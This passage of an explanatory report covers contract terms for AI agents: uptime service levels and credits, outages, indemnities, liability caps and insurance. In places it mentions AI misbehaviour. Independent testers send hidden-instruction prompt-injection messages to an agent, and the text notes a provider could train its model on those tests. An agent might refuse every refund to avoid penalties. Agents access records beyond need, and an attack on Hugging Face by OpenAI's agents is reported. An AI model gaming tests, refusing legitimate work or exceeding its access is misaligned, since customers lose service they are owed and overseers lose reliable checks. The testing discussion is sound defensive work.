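The customer usually has to claim the credit and supply the evidence. AWS must receive a support case by the end of the second billing cycle after the incident, including the availability in every affected five-minute interval and the customer's request logs. Microsoft allows 60 days for its Azure cloud services and Google allows 30, while Atlassian (2026), which sells workplace software, allows 15 days from the end of the month. The provider then checks the claim against its own records and decides whether to pay.

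Credits can also be automatic. Under the *Amazon Compute Service Level Agreement* (2022), AWS waives the hourly charge for a virtual server that is unavailable for more than six minutes of that hour, without the customer having to ask.

### What a credit is worth

The travel company pays $600,000 a year for its model, or $50,000 a month. Suppose the service fails for five hours during a wave of flight cancellations, and the company loses $400,000 in bookings and overtime pay. On Bedrock's scale it would receive a 10% credit, worth $5,000, or 1.25% of its loss.

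| Total outage in a 30-day month | Uptime | Credit | Value on a $50,000 bill | Share of a $400,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 43.2 minutes | 99.9% or more | None | $0 | 0% |
| Up to 7 hours 12 minutes | 99.0% to 99.9% | 10% | $5,000 | 1.25% |
| Up to 36 hours | 95.0% to 99.0% | 25% | $12,500 | 3.1% |
| More than 36 hours | Below 95.0% | 100% | $50,000 | 12.5% |

The credit stays at $5,000 from the 44th minute to the end of the seventh hour, so it gives the provider no reason to hurry during that time. The credit is also only a discount on future bills, so it is worth little to a customer that wants to leave.

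The travel company usually can't sue for the other $395,000, because the SLA makes credits its "sole and exclusive remedy". Google applies this limit to missed service levels, while Microsoft applies it to "any performance or availability issues". If a model on Microsoft's cloud misread a fare rule, Microsoft could argue that this was a performance issue. Under that reading, the travel company would get nothing, because Microsoft's SLA offers no credit for wrong answers. The travel company would reply that the clause covers the speed and availability of the service, not the accuracy of a model's output.

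### The AWS outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, DynamoDB failed in Northern Virginia, one of AWS's largest regions. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two copies of a program that maintains the service's internet addresses were running at once. One had fallen behind and replaced the current list of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old list as out of date, which left no addresses. Customers could not connect to DynamoDB for 172 minutes, until 2:40 a.m. on 20 October.

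Other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, so problems continued after it recovered. EC2, which rents out virtual servers, could not start new ones normally until 1:50 that afternoon. Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) reports that this hit transport, trading and logistics companies hardest, because they needed extra servers for the morning rush.

Parametrix estimates that US companies lost between $500 million and $650 million in the Amazon Web Services outage. It sells insurance against such outages, so it benefits if customers think outages are expensive. The analytics firm CyberCube put insured losses at $38 million to $581 million, and Insurance Business' *Amazon Web Services outage losses could reach $581M* reports that the firm expected most losses to fall near the lower end. The two estimates aren't directly comparable because CyberCube counted only insured losses, and many policies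 cover only outages longer than 8 to 12 hours.

DynamoDB was down for 172 of October's 44,640 minutes, so its uptime was about 99.61% and AWS owed a 10% credit. AWS would have owed 25% only if the outage had lasted almost seven and a half hours.

Even the 10% credit was not certain. The SLA counts a request as an error if DynamoDB processed it and it failed with an error code, but during the outage many requests never reached DynamoDB. On a strict reading these were not errors, and the SLA lets AWS decide whether to give credits for problems its formula doesn't cover. But AWS described the event as a period of increased error rates, so it would have found it hard to insist on the strict reading.

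Customers that could not start new servers had a weaker claim. Under the EC2 agreement, a server is unavailable only if it has no external connectivity, and AWS reports that servers already running stayed healthy throughout. But Parametrix recorded EC2 as largely unavailable during the first few hours, so a claim could have depended heavily on the customer's own logs.

The credit also depends on the bill for the service that failed. Suppose a company pays AWS $48,000 a month for servers and $2,000 for DynamoDB, and a DynamoDB outage stops all its sales. If the company loses $400,000, it receives a credit of $200, which is 10% of its monthly DynamoDB bill.

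Many of the affected companies were not AWS customers. Parametrix found disruption at roughly 30% of the more than 7,000 online service providers it monitors. A business that used one of those services could claim only from its supplier, whose contract might exclude an AWS failure as outside the supplier's control.

### Weak compensation

Cloud contracts favoured providers long before AI agents. In 2010, researchers at Queen Mary University of London surveyed 31 standard contracts from 27 providers. Brookings' *The Terms They Are A-Changin'* reports that many of these contracts had clauses that could significantly harm customers' interests.

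Large customers have tried to change these terms. *Negotiating Cloud Contracts* (Hon, Millard and Walden, 2012) draws on interviews with providers, customers and others in the market, and finds that service levels and the provider's liability were among the six most negotiated subjects. Hon, Millard and Walden expected concessions in large deals to filter down into standard terms, but credits are still not generous. In *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency* (Bloomberg Government, October 2025), the lawyer Melissa Ventrone says that customers have limited ability to negotiate better terms with AWS unless they are also giant companies.

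Nobody appears to have published figures on how many customers claim the credits they are due. Small customers have little reason to claim them. One that pays $500 a month would get $50 for a five-hour outage, less than the cost of an engineer's time to collect the logs. Resellers can help by claiming for many customers at once. The software reseller Crayon writes in *Claiming SLA Credit for Microsoft Service Outages* that it will generally do this after a major Microsoft outage longer than eight hours. After a shorter outage, customers may have to ask.

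### Credits as a signal

Even if a service credit barely compensates customers, it could help them identify a reliable provider if an unreliable one can't afford to match it. Suppose a reliable provider misses its uptime target in 2% of months and an unreliable one in 20%. A 10% credit costs the reliable provider 0.2% of its revenue and the unreliable one 2%, so the unreliable provider can easily afford to offer the same credit. A 90% credit would cost the reliable provider 1.8% and the unreliable one 18%, which the unreliable provider probably couldn't afford.

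At least one smaller company, Vespa, offers a large credit. Its *Service Level Agreement* gives a 90% credit if monthly uptime falls below 99.5%. The big cloud companies' credits are much less informative because they are small and similar. DynamoDB and Bedrock, for example, both use a scale of 10%, 25% and 100%.

Providers advertise their uptime targets. *Amazon Neptune announces 99.99% availability Service Level Agreement* (2025) presents an increase in the Neptune database's target, from 99.90% to 99.99%, as a sign of AWS's commitment to reliability. The announcement shows that AWS thinks buyers care about the target, but it doesn't show that the database became more reliable.

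Losing customers could cost a provider far more than credits do. If the travel company would otherwise stay for three more years, it would bring in another $1.8 million in revenue. An outage that drove away 3 of 1,000 such customers would cost the provider $5.4 million in revenue, while giving all 1,000 a $5,000 credit would cost $5 million.

It is much less clear whether customers leave. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) suggests that reliability may become critical to how companies choose an AI provider, but that is a forecast. Changing cloud provider is expensive and may not help much. Microsoft's Azure Front Door, which delivers websites and applications, had widespread problems nine days after the AWS outage, according to Actuarial Review's *Amazon AWS and Microsoft AFD Outages*. The market is also concentrated. *Dear Cloud, I Think We Have Trust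 Issues* (Lynn, 2021) cites figures showing that five companies held nearly 77% of the cloud infrastructure market in 2018.

Some customers decide that even a backup is not worth the money. Aimee Cardwell, a former security chief at UnitedHealth Group, told Bloomberg Government that a company would need to switch to a backup system in an outage of more than 12 hours, but questioned whether switching was worth the cost for a four-hour outage.

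After the October outage, AWS apologised, published a detailed account of its mistakes and disabled the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix it. Concern for its reputation probably explains some of this, though AWS also needs DynamoDB to run its own services. The contracts themselves show that credits compensate customers badly, but the argument that credits discipline providers still lacks its most important evidence, a count of customers who left after a missed target.

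### What model providers promise

Deployers can buy the same kind of model with different uptime promises. Anthropic's *Service tiers* says its standard service offers "best-effort availability", which doesn't guarantee any particular uptime. Anthropic's Priority Tier "targets" 99.5%, but is no longer sold. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* offers a 99.9% uptime SLA. Enterprise customers buy Scale Tier in advance for at least 30 days, and the smallest purchase for GPT-5.5 costs $750 a day, or $22,500 for 30 days.

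Microsoft promises 99.9% uptime for OpenAI's models on Azure, according to *Azure OpenAI SLA and Support*, a guide from Redress Compliance, a consultancy that advises software buyers. The guide warns that a claim for service credits is likely to fail if the customer did not open a support case during the outage.

| Where the deployer buys access | Uptime | Credits for missed uptime | Promise about speed |
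|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 99.9% on Scale Tier | Not in the published offer | Yes, on Scale Tier |
| Anthropic | No promise on the standard tier | None | None |
| Microsoft Azure | 99.9% | 10% or 25% | Yes, on reserved capacity |
| Google Cloud | 99.5%, or 95% for some models | 10%, 25% or 50% | Yes, for three Gemini 2.5 models on reserved capacity |
| AWS Bedrock | 99.9% | 10%, 25% or 100% | None in the SLA |

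A travel company that wants an uptime promise for Claude can get one by buying access through Bedrock instead of from Anthropic. However, the Bedrock agreement excludes outages caused by underlying software that makes a model crash repeatedly or stop working. If Anthropic's software caused the failure, AWS could refuse a service credit, and the travel company would have no contract with Anthropic.

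In *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025), AWS says that its service for customers who reserve capacity targets 99.5% uptime, which is lower than the 99.9% in Bedrock's SLA. One possible reason is that the SLA counts only replies with error code 500 as errors. It excludes 503, the standard code for a temporarily overloaded service, although DynamoDB's SLA counts it.

Providers tend to make weaker promises for new models. Google's speed promise covers only the Gemini 2.5 family, although its current model is Gemini 4. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* states that its faster service has no speed SLA for GPT-6 Astra, while some enterprise agreements provide credits if earlier models are slow. Providers have less experience running a new model and can't predict demand for it as well, so they have reason to wait before making promises.

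Customers may also struggle to check the figures. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI "Priority" Tier SLA*, a developer complains that the company describes its speed measure too vaguely for customers to reproduce it. OpenAI's public status page reports uptime across all its customers and models, and OpenAI notes there that individual customers' experience may differ.

Uptime of 99.9% is a demanding promise for an AI service. Uptime Institute reports that the Claude API was available for about 99.05% of the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. A 99.9% target would have allowed about two hours. If Bedrock's credit scale had applied and availability had been about the same each month, the travel company would have received $15,000 over the three months, compared with nothing on Anthropic's standard tier.

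None of these SLAs measures whether the model's answers are right.

### An existing service level for security

Microsoft's SLA for its email service comes much closer to a safety guarantee. Customers get a 25% credit if the service lets through a known virus that infects them. Microsoft also promises to detect at least 99% of spam each day, and the credit grows with the share of the month in which it misses that target.

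Microsoft could meet the spam target by blocking almost all email, so it also gives credits if its filter blocks too much legitimate business email, starting at more than one message in 250,000. An agent contract needs both kinds of measure. If the travel company penalised its integrator only for wrong refunds, the integrator could avoid penalties by having the agent refuse every request. The company should also penalise the integrator when the agent refuses refunds that travellers are due.

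The promise is workable partly because Microsoft has narrowed it. A virus counts as known only if widely used commercial scanners can detect it, so the service level does not cover new attacks. The infection must also be "non-purposeful", so customers can't earn a credit by infecting themselves. The service level also excludes phishing, in which a message tricks a person into giving something away. Hidden instructions that trick an AI agent are more like phishing than like a known virus.

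These limits still leave room for dispute. Customers must acknowledge that classifying spam is "subjective" and accept Microsoft's good-faith estimate of how much it caught. That may be tolerable when the credit is a share of an email bill, but a travel company would be unwise to let its supplier decide whether a $4 million payment was an error.

### Measuring safety like uptime

A 30-day month contains 8,640 five-minute intervals, so a customer can soon tell from a provider's uptime whether it is reliable. Serious agent failures are too rare to judge a provider this quickly. Suppose one provider's model has a 10% chance of causing a $6 million loss each year and another's has a 20% chance. The riskier model would still have an 80% chance of causing no loss in a given year, so a deployer would need 14 years without a loss to rule out the higher risk with 95% confidence.

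Service credits are also far too small to motivate providers to prevent such losses. In the earlier example, better training costs the provider $180,000 a year and cuts the chance of the loss by five percentage points. If the penalty were a full month's fees of $50,000, the training would save the provider an average of $2,500 a year in penalties.

Ordinary mistakes are common enough to measure, but a month may be too short to measure them reliably. Suppose the integrator promises no more than one wrong refund in 1,000, and the travel company's staff check a random 3,000 refunds each month. They would find three errors on average if the integrator just met its promise, and six if the true rate were twice as high. A rule that triggers a credit at six or more errors would catch the doubled rate in only about 55% of months, and would penalise an integrator that had just met its promise in about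 8%. A full year of these checks would almost always distinguish the two rates.

When attacks are rare, the parties can measure how the agent performs in tests instead of counting accidents. Each month, an independent tester could send 1,000 messages with hidden instructions to a copy of the agent that can't move real money, and count how many succeed. The provider might train its model to pass those tests, so the tester should keep them secret and change them regularly. The tests only cover attacks the tester can think of, but they are still far more informative than waiting for a loss.

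| Possible service level | How often it yields data | Likely dispute | How a supplier could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds per 1,000 | Daily | Whether a refund was due | Send difficult requests to the travel company's staff |
| Hidden instructions that succeed in tests | As often as the parties test | Whether the tests resemble real attacks | Train the model on the tests |
| Time taken to respond to a serious incident | Only after an incident | How serious the incident was | Classify it as minor |
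| Nights with losses above $1 million | Perhaps once in ten years | Who caused the loss | Take the risk and expect a clean record |

### Performance terms in agent deals

Law firms already recommend terms that go beyond uptime. Mayer Brown separates promises about delivering a project and keeping it running from promises about how well the agent works and what the business gains. An integrator might promise, for example, a high rate of successful tool use or faster refunds. Because an agent can give different answers to the same request, the firm advises against accepting it after one successful test. The contract could instead require the agent to reach agreed accuracy and speed thresholds on a large set of test cases.

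Integrators will argue that results depend on the customer too. If the travel company gives the agent outdated fare rules, the integrator should not pay for the resulting mistakes. Mayer Brown would excuse the integrator only if it reported the problem promptly, tried to limit the effects, continued the rest of the work and showed that the problem had caused the missed target. Showing the cause depends on the logs the parties agreed to keep.

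If accuracy is too hard to measure, Faegre Drinker suggests basing payment on the money the agent saves compared with past spending. The firm concedes that this would not resolve concerns about accuracy. It could make them worse, because paying for savings would draw effort away from unmeasured safety work.

Morgan Lewis describes contracts that set response times by the severity of the incident, and others that require the vendor to retrain a faulty model within a fixed period. A customer may also insist on "shadow-mode" operation, in which a new version runs alongside the existing process without affecting real decisions until it has proved reliable. After each model update, the travel company could use this mode to compare the new version's refund decisions with those its staff approved.

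Response times are the easiest of these to turn into a service level because they can be timed. The sample clauses for stopping the agent and reporting incidents already do this. They require the provider to pay for each minute or day of delay, which, unlike credits on the standard scale, gives it a reason to act quickly even after it has missed the deadline.

A travel company that negotiates a safety service level must also change the clause that makes credits its only remedy. Otherwise, it could give up a possible $600,000 damages claim over the mistaken refunds and get only a credit of at most one month's fees ($50,000).

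## Indemnities, liability caps and insurance

A service credit is worth at most a month's fees, but Anthropic and OpenAI accept unlimited liability for one kind of claim, that the model's output infringes a copyright. If someone sues the travel company on those grounds, the provider will defend the case and pay the judgment. Neither company's standard terms offer similar protection for harm done by an agent.

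### What the copyright indemnities cover

Microsoft promised in September 2023 to cover copyright claims against businesses that used its Copilot products. Google followed in October, OpenAI in November and Anthropic in December.

Anthropic covers claims that a customer's paid use of its services violates intellectual property rights, including claims about the data Anthropic used to train the model. Anthropic chooses the lawyers and decides whether to settle, but the customer can reasonably reject a settlement that requires the customer to admit wrongdoing. A customer that reports a claim late can lose the protection if the delay seriously harms the defence.

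OpenAI does not have to pay for an infringing output if:

- the customer or its users knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe;
- they disabled, ignored or did not use a relevant citation, filtering or safety feature;
- someone changed the output, or used it in combination with products that OpenAI did not provide;
- the customer had no right to use the input or the files with which it adapted the model;
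- the claim is about a trademark that the customer used in business; or
- the output came from another company's content.

The exclusion for combined products could remove much of the protection for agents, which almost always work through other companies' software. Suppose the refund agent copies a page from a guidebook into an email to a traveller. OpenAI could refuse to cover the publisher's claim because the travel company's email program sent the text, even though that program had nothing to do with the copying. Anthropic's exclusion applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination, so the travel company would probably keep its protection.

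OpenAI's condition about safety features is also strict. The feature must be "relevant", but the clause does not require that using it would have prevented the infringement.

### Why providers cover copyright and not agents

The difference may arise partly because providers, not their customers, control the training data. The exclusions are consistent with this, because most of them concern things the customer controls, such as its inputs and its use of trademarks. But control alone cannot explain the difference, because the provider also controls much of what makes a model misread a fare rule and does not pay for the resulting losses.

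Cost explains more. Authors and publishers mostly sue the provider itself over training, so it must defend its models in court whether or not it has promised to protect its customers. The same arguments about the same data will decide many of the claims, and American law limits statutory damages to $150,000 per work, so a provider can roughly estimate its exposure from the cases it is already fighting. The cost of an agent's mistake depends far more on the deployer, and the same misreading could cost one customer $50 and the travel company $4 million.

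Copyright claims can still be very large. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books, and Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover the settlement. The case concerned Anthropic's own copying, so Anthropic would have faced it even if it had offered customers no indemnity.

Competition probably explains the timing. Four large companies made similar promises within four months, when news of copyright lawsuits was making business customers nervous. A promise to cover agents' mistakes would attract the riskiest customers, the problem Hay and Spier describe. Copyright risk varies less between customers because it comes largely from the model.

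### A safety indemnity with conditions

Conditions like those in the copyright indemnities could keep out the riskiest customers. The provider could promise to pay for refunds and disclosures that the travel company did not authorise, as long as the company:

- kept the provider's safety features switched on;
- required a person's approval once refunds reached $20,000 in a night;
- gave the agent access to only one booking record at a time; and
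- kept the agreed logs.

Unlike an ordinary indemnity, this one would also have to cover the travel company's own losses. Otherwise, the company would still pay for the wrong refunds.

The conditions would make the promise much cheaper. If they reduced the worst likely loss from $6 million to $500,000, and the chance of that loss was 1% a year, the average cost would be $5,000 a year, or less than 1% of the travel company's annual fee. But one faulty update could still affect many customers. If it harmed 1,000 of them, the provider could owe $500 million, so it would want to cap its total payments for a single event.

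After a loss, the provider would also have a reason to search the agent's settings for any condition that had been broken. An agent may have dozens of settings, and a harmless lapse in one should not cancel the protection. The contract could follow Anthropic's wording and reduce the payment only to the extent that the lapse caused the loss. The provider could also check the settings before cover begins, and the travel company could automatically notify it of each change.

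With those changes, a safety indemnity looks workable for losses that software limits can contain. It would suit an agent that issues refunds better than one that gives medical advice, because a payment limit can't contain the harm from bad advice. It would also avoid many arguments about whether a defect or an attacker caused the loss, because the provider would pay either way.

### When courts set a cap aside

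A deployer without such an indemnity can recover losses above the liability cap only if the cap does not apply. Courts usually enforce caps between businesses, but most legal systems do not let a company limit its liability for its own fraud or deliberate harm. They differ on whether a cap can cover gross negligence (extreme carelessness) and on how they treat unfair terms.

California law governs Anthropic's contracts with customers outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, even if it leaves the victim some compensation. The rule covers a deliberate breach of contract only if the party also violated a separate legal duty. In a 2007 case about a child who drowned at a city camp, the same court held that a release from liability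 for future gross negligence is generally unenforceable. It is less clear how far that decision applies to a cap agreed between businesses.

New York's leading case, *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), involved an alarm company whose dispatcher ignored fire signals from a burning skyscraper. The court held that the company could not rely on its contract's limits if its conduct amounted to gross negligence. A provider whose staff ignored repeated warnings while a refund agent paid out money all night might be in a similar position. But in 2020 New York's highest court narrowed the rule for contract claims, so that gross negligence defeats only clauses that remove liability or reduce it to a nominal sum. A provider would argue that $600,000 is not nominal.

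English law gives gross negligence no special status, but the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets courts reject an unreasonable cap in a supplier's standard terms. The court must consider whether the supplier had the resources to pay and could have insured itself. In *St Albans v. ICL* (1996), a computer company's software miscounted a council's taxpayers, so the council set its local tax too low. The Court of Appeal refused to apply the company's £100,000 cap, partly because the company had £50 million of insurance. English courts are more willing to enforce a cap that two experienced businesses negotiated.

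The EU has no single rule for liability caps between businesses, and its main directive on unfair terms protects only consumers. German courts also review standard terms between businesses, and generally do not let a supplier use them to limit liability for gross negligence. French courts disregard a clause that deprives the contract's main promise of its substance.

A British travel company may not benefit from the English rules, because Anthropic's terms place its contracts with British and EU customers under Irish law. Irish law has no equally broad reasonableness test for service contracts between businesses.

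### Delta's case against CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped its liability in the "single-digit millions", which is less than 2% of the losses Delta claims.

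Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. Besides breach of contract, it claimed gross negligence, computer trespass and fraud, and these additional claims gave it a possible way past the cap. Delta said CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. It also said it had received the update despite having switched off automatic updates.

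CrowdStrike asked the court to dismiss most of the case, citing Georgia's economic loss rule, which usually limits a company to contract claims if a broken contract has cost it only money. In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed the claims for gross negligence and trespass to go ahead. She also allowed a narrower fraud claim about CrowdStrike's promise not to create an unauthorised "back door" into Delta's systems.

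The judge had to assume at that stage that Delta's allegations were true, so her ruling did not decide whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent or how much it might owe. Gross negligence is hard to prove in Georgia, where the law defines it as a failure to use even slight care. CrowdStrike's lawyer said he expected the court to reject the case or limit damages to the single-digit millions.

CrowdStrike also argues that Delta made its own losses worse, because other airlines recovered faster and Delta turned down CrowdStrike's help. The US government separately investigated Delta's disruption and has closed the investigation, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

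The travel company's closest equivalent to Delta's claim would be that the provider released its April model without testing it. Delta's allegation is unusually simple because a test on one machine would have revealed the fault. An AI provider will almost always have run some tests, and a model that misreads a fare rule once in 100,000 requests would pass most of them. The travel company would then have to use the provider's own records to prove that the provider took hardly any care in testing.

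### Disputes the public cannot see

Anyone can read Delta's allegations and the judge's ruling because the case went to court. A dispute over Anthropic's terms would normally go to arbitration, where a single private arbitrator decides the case in San Francisco, or in Dublin for customers from the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. The parties must first spend up to 45 days trying to settle.

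Arbitration hearings are private, and the parties rarely publish the result. The result may become public if the loser refuses to pay and the winner asks a court to enforce the award. The terms also let either side ask a court for remedies other than damages, such as an order to protect confidential information.

Private arbitration lets the companies examine an AI agent's safety filters without showing attackers how they work, and choose an arbitrator who understands software. But other deployers cannot learn from the case whether mistaken refunds count as a direct loss. The provider learns from every dispute over its terms, while most customers will be in only one. The companies also have very little chance to appeal if the arbitrator misreads the liability cap.

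Anthropic's customers also give up the right to join a class action. If one update harmed 1,000 small deployers, each would have to bring its own case. A company that pays $500 a month could recover at most $6,000 under the cap, which would probably not cover its legal fees.

Third parties have not agreed to arbitrate, so their lawsuits usually remain public. Court records of agent failures will therefore overrepresent third-party claims compared with claims by deployers against providers.

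### What an indemnity is worth

An unlimited indemnity is worth only what the company giving it can pay. Suppose an integrator with $3 million in assets promises to cover every loss its refund agents cause. If the agents fail at 50 travel companies on the same night, and each loses $6 million, the integrator can pay each company $60,000, or 1% of its loss.

Insurance could fill the gap, but deployers need to check what the policy covers. *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts*, a guide by the law firm Honigman, warns that technology suppliers' policies often exclude losses from hallucinations or from data that a model discloses. An integrator's insurance certificate may therefore be little evidence that the policy covers such losses. Some deployers ask their supplier to add them to its policy, but this does not help if the policy excludes the loss.

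Honigman argues that suppliers limit their liability because they cannot insure these risks. This explanation is plausible for a small integrator but weaker for the largest providers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand. Paying $6 million to each of 1,000 customers would use less than 5% of it. Anthropic has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing, so not all of the money is free for other uses. Even so, its refusal to cover refund agents is mainly a decision about price and risk.

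In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It also disclosed that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). Companies have a legal incentive to list every serious risk in such filings, so the warning does not show that Anthropic expects a catastrophe.

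### New exclusions and new policies

Until recently, most insurance policies neither explicitly included nor excluded AI risks, which the industry calls "silent" cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 study by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in such policies, according to *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026). The study's co-authors included researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI.

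AIUC sells insurance for agents, so it gains if businesses doubt their existing cover. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry call the warnings overblown and see them as part of a campaign to sell new products.

Insurers are now stating explicitly whether they cover AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion to general liability policies for injury and property damage arising from generative AI. Rosanes reports that other insurers, including CFC, have added wording that expressly covers some AI risks. The broker Willis found that during 2025 some professional liability insurers began covering AI explicitly, while others began excluding it completely.

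Whether the travel company's own insurance pays could depend on what caused the failure. The table shows the likely result under common types of policy, though their wording varies.

| Policy | $4 million in wrong refunds | $2 million in claims over leaked records |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Unlikely, because a mistaken payment is not injury or property damage | Unlikely, because many policies exclude data leaks |
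| Cyber | Possible if an attacker tricked the agent, but unlikely if the model misread a rule | Likely, unless the policy excludes AI |
| Crime | Possible if an attacker stole the money | Unlikely |
| Technology errors and omissions | Unlikely, because the policy is for companies that supply technology | Unlikely, for the same reason |

Cyber insurers also have to decide whether an agent can count as an attacker, which BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) describes as an open question. A policy that covers "unauthorised access" clearly applies when a hacker steals a password, but it is harder to apply to a refund agent that uses its own password to open records it did not need.

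In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that insurers were preparing for multimillion-dollar claims over runaway agents. According to 金融界's Chinese-language summary, *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔* (2026), incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents led insurers and their lawyers to study whether the insurers would have to pay. Insurance executives also feared lawsuits against the heads of AI companies, which could lead to claims under directors' and officers' insurance.

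Directors and officers insurance protects company leaders who are sued over their decisions. It is not meant to compensate deployers, and Honigman notes that some of these policies now have optional exclusions for any claim arising from AI. The report is evidence of what insurers fear, not of how many claims they will receive or pay.

Even a policy that covers the loss may not pay quickly. United Airlines claimed on its cyber insurance for losses from the CrowdStrike outage. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that the insurer told a federal court it owed nothing because third parties had already compensated United in full. A deployer should therefore check how accepting a payment from its provider affects its insurance claim.

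### Whether insurers can act as private regulators

An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can refuse to cover a careless company or charge it more. AIUC builds its business on this idea, combining insurance with audits and a safety standard for agents called AIUC-1 (Fortune, 2025). According to Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance*, CyberCube advises insurers to look at what an agent has permission to do, what safeguards apply before it takes a serious action, and how well the company monitors the agent.

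Insurance can also make a deployer less careful. In the earlier example, the travel company supervises its agent only if it bears at least half of the $6 million loss, and few businesses would buy a policy that left them to bear that much. An insurer could instead reduce the premium by up to $240,000, the expected loss that supervision prevents each year, if the company supervises the agent. Such a discount, like a contractual standard of care, works better for getting deployers to set payment limits than for keeping their staff attentive.

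*Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites earlier successes, including the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists studied old malpractice claims to learn how patients were harmed. Many injuries involved breathing problems that better monitoring could have caught, and the findings supported new monitoring standards.

Insurers have much less data on AI agents. The actuary Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, identifies thin audit trails and unpredictable behaviour as the main obstacles to pricing their risks. Serious losses are also rare. Suppose an insurer covers 500 deployers that use a particular safeguard and 500 that do not, and the safeguard halves the yearly risk of a large loss from 1% to 0.5%. The insurer would need about nine years of claims to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and by then the models and the attacks would have changed many times.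 Insurers can learn sooner from tests and records of near misses.

Many deployers may also suffer large losses at once. If 1,000 insured deployers each had an independent 1% chance of losing $6 million in a year, the insurer would expect to pay about $60 million a year and would almost never pay more than $120 million. But if 300 of them used the same model and one update made all their agents fail, the insurer would owe $1.8 billion, equal to 30 years of expected claims. The insurer could reduce this risk by setting a low limit on each policy, but the travel company would then face the same problem it has with the provider's cap.

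*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry shares data and develops common standards. For the worst events, it suggests an insurer owned jointly by AI developers, bonds whose investors lose money after a catastrophe, and government support. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends that the law require insurance for some uses of AI, so that companies that would otherwise go without it have to buy it.

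Insurers have more influence over deployers than over providers. They can make the travel company set a refund limit because the company needs insurance, whereas Anthropic can pay for ordinary agent failures from its own funds. An insurer that pays the travel company usually takes over its claim against the provider, but the liability cap still applies, so the provider has little more reason to improve the model than before.

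## Harm to people outside the contract

An insurer that takes over the travel company's claim is bound by the provider's liability cap, because the travel company agreed to it. The travellers whose records leaked never agreed to the cap, so they can claim their full $2 million from any company that is legally responsible.

### Why a contract cannot remove the claim

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that the duty to take reasonable care does not come from a contract, although a contract can sometimes limit it. A contract between two companies therefore cannot take away a stranger's rights. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, quoted in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), writes that terms dividing responsibility between businesses "do not bind consumers or regulators".

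The contract can still matter as evidence. If the travel company had promised the provider that a person would check each message before the agent sent it, the provider could argue that it reasonably relied on that promise. A contract can also give outsiders extra rights. English law, for example, lets a third party enforce a term that the companies meant to benefit that person.

The contract can determine who pays in the end. Suppose a court finds both companies careless with the booking records and, as many legal systems allow, makes each liable for the whole $2 million. The travellers can collect from either company, and the two then settle up under their contract. The table assumes that the standard terms make the travel company repay the provider in full.

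| Situation | Travellers receive | Travel company finally pays | Provider finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard terms, and both companies can pay | $2 million | $2 million | Nothing |
| Negotiated terms under which the provider covers leaks up to $1 million | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Standard terms, but the travel company has only $500,000 left | $2 million | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
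| The same, but the court holds only the travel company liable | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |

The negotiated indemnity moves $1 million between the companies but makes no difference to the travellers, who lose money only if the travel company cannot pay and they have no claim against the provider. A company that has just paid out $4 million in mistaken refunds could easily be unable to pay.

### What courts have decided

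In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares for a grandmother's funeral. It answered that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, so the airline refused to refund the difference.

Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the claim "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812,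 including interest and fees.

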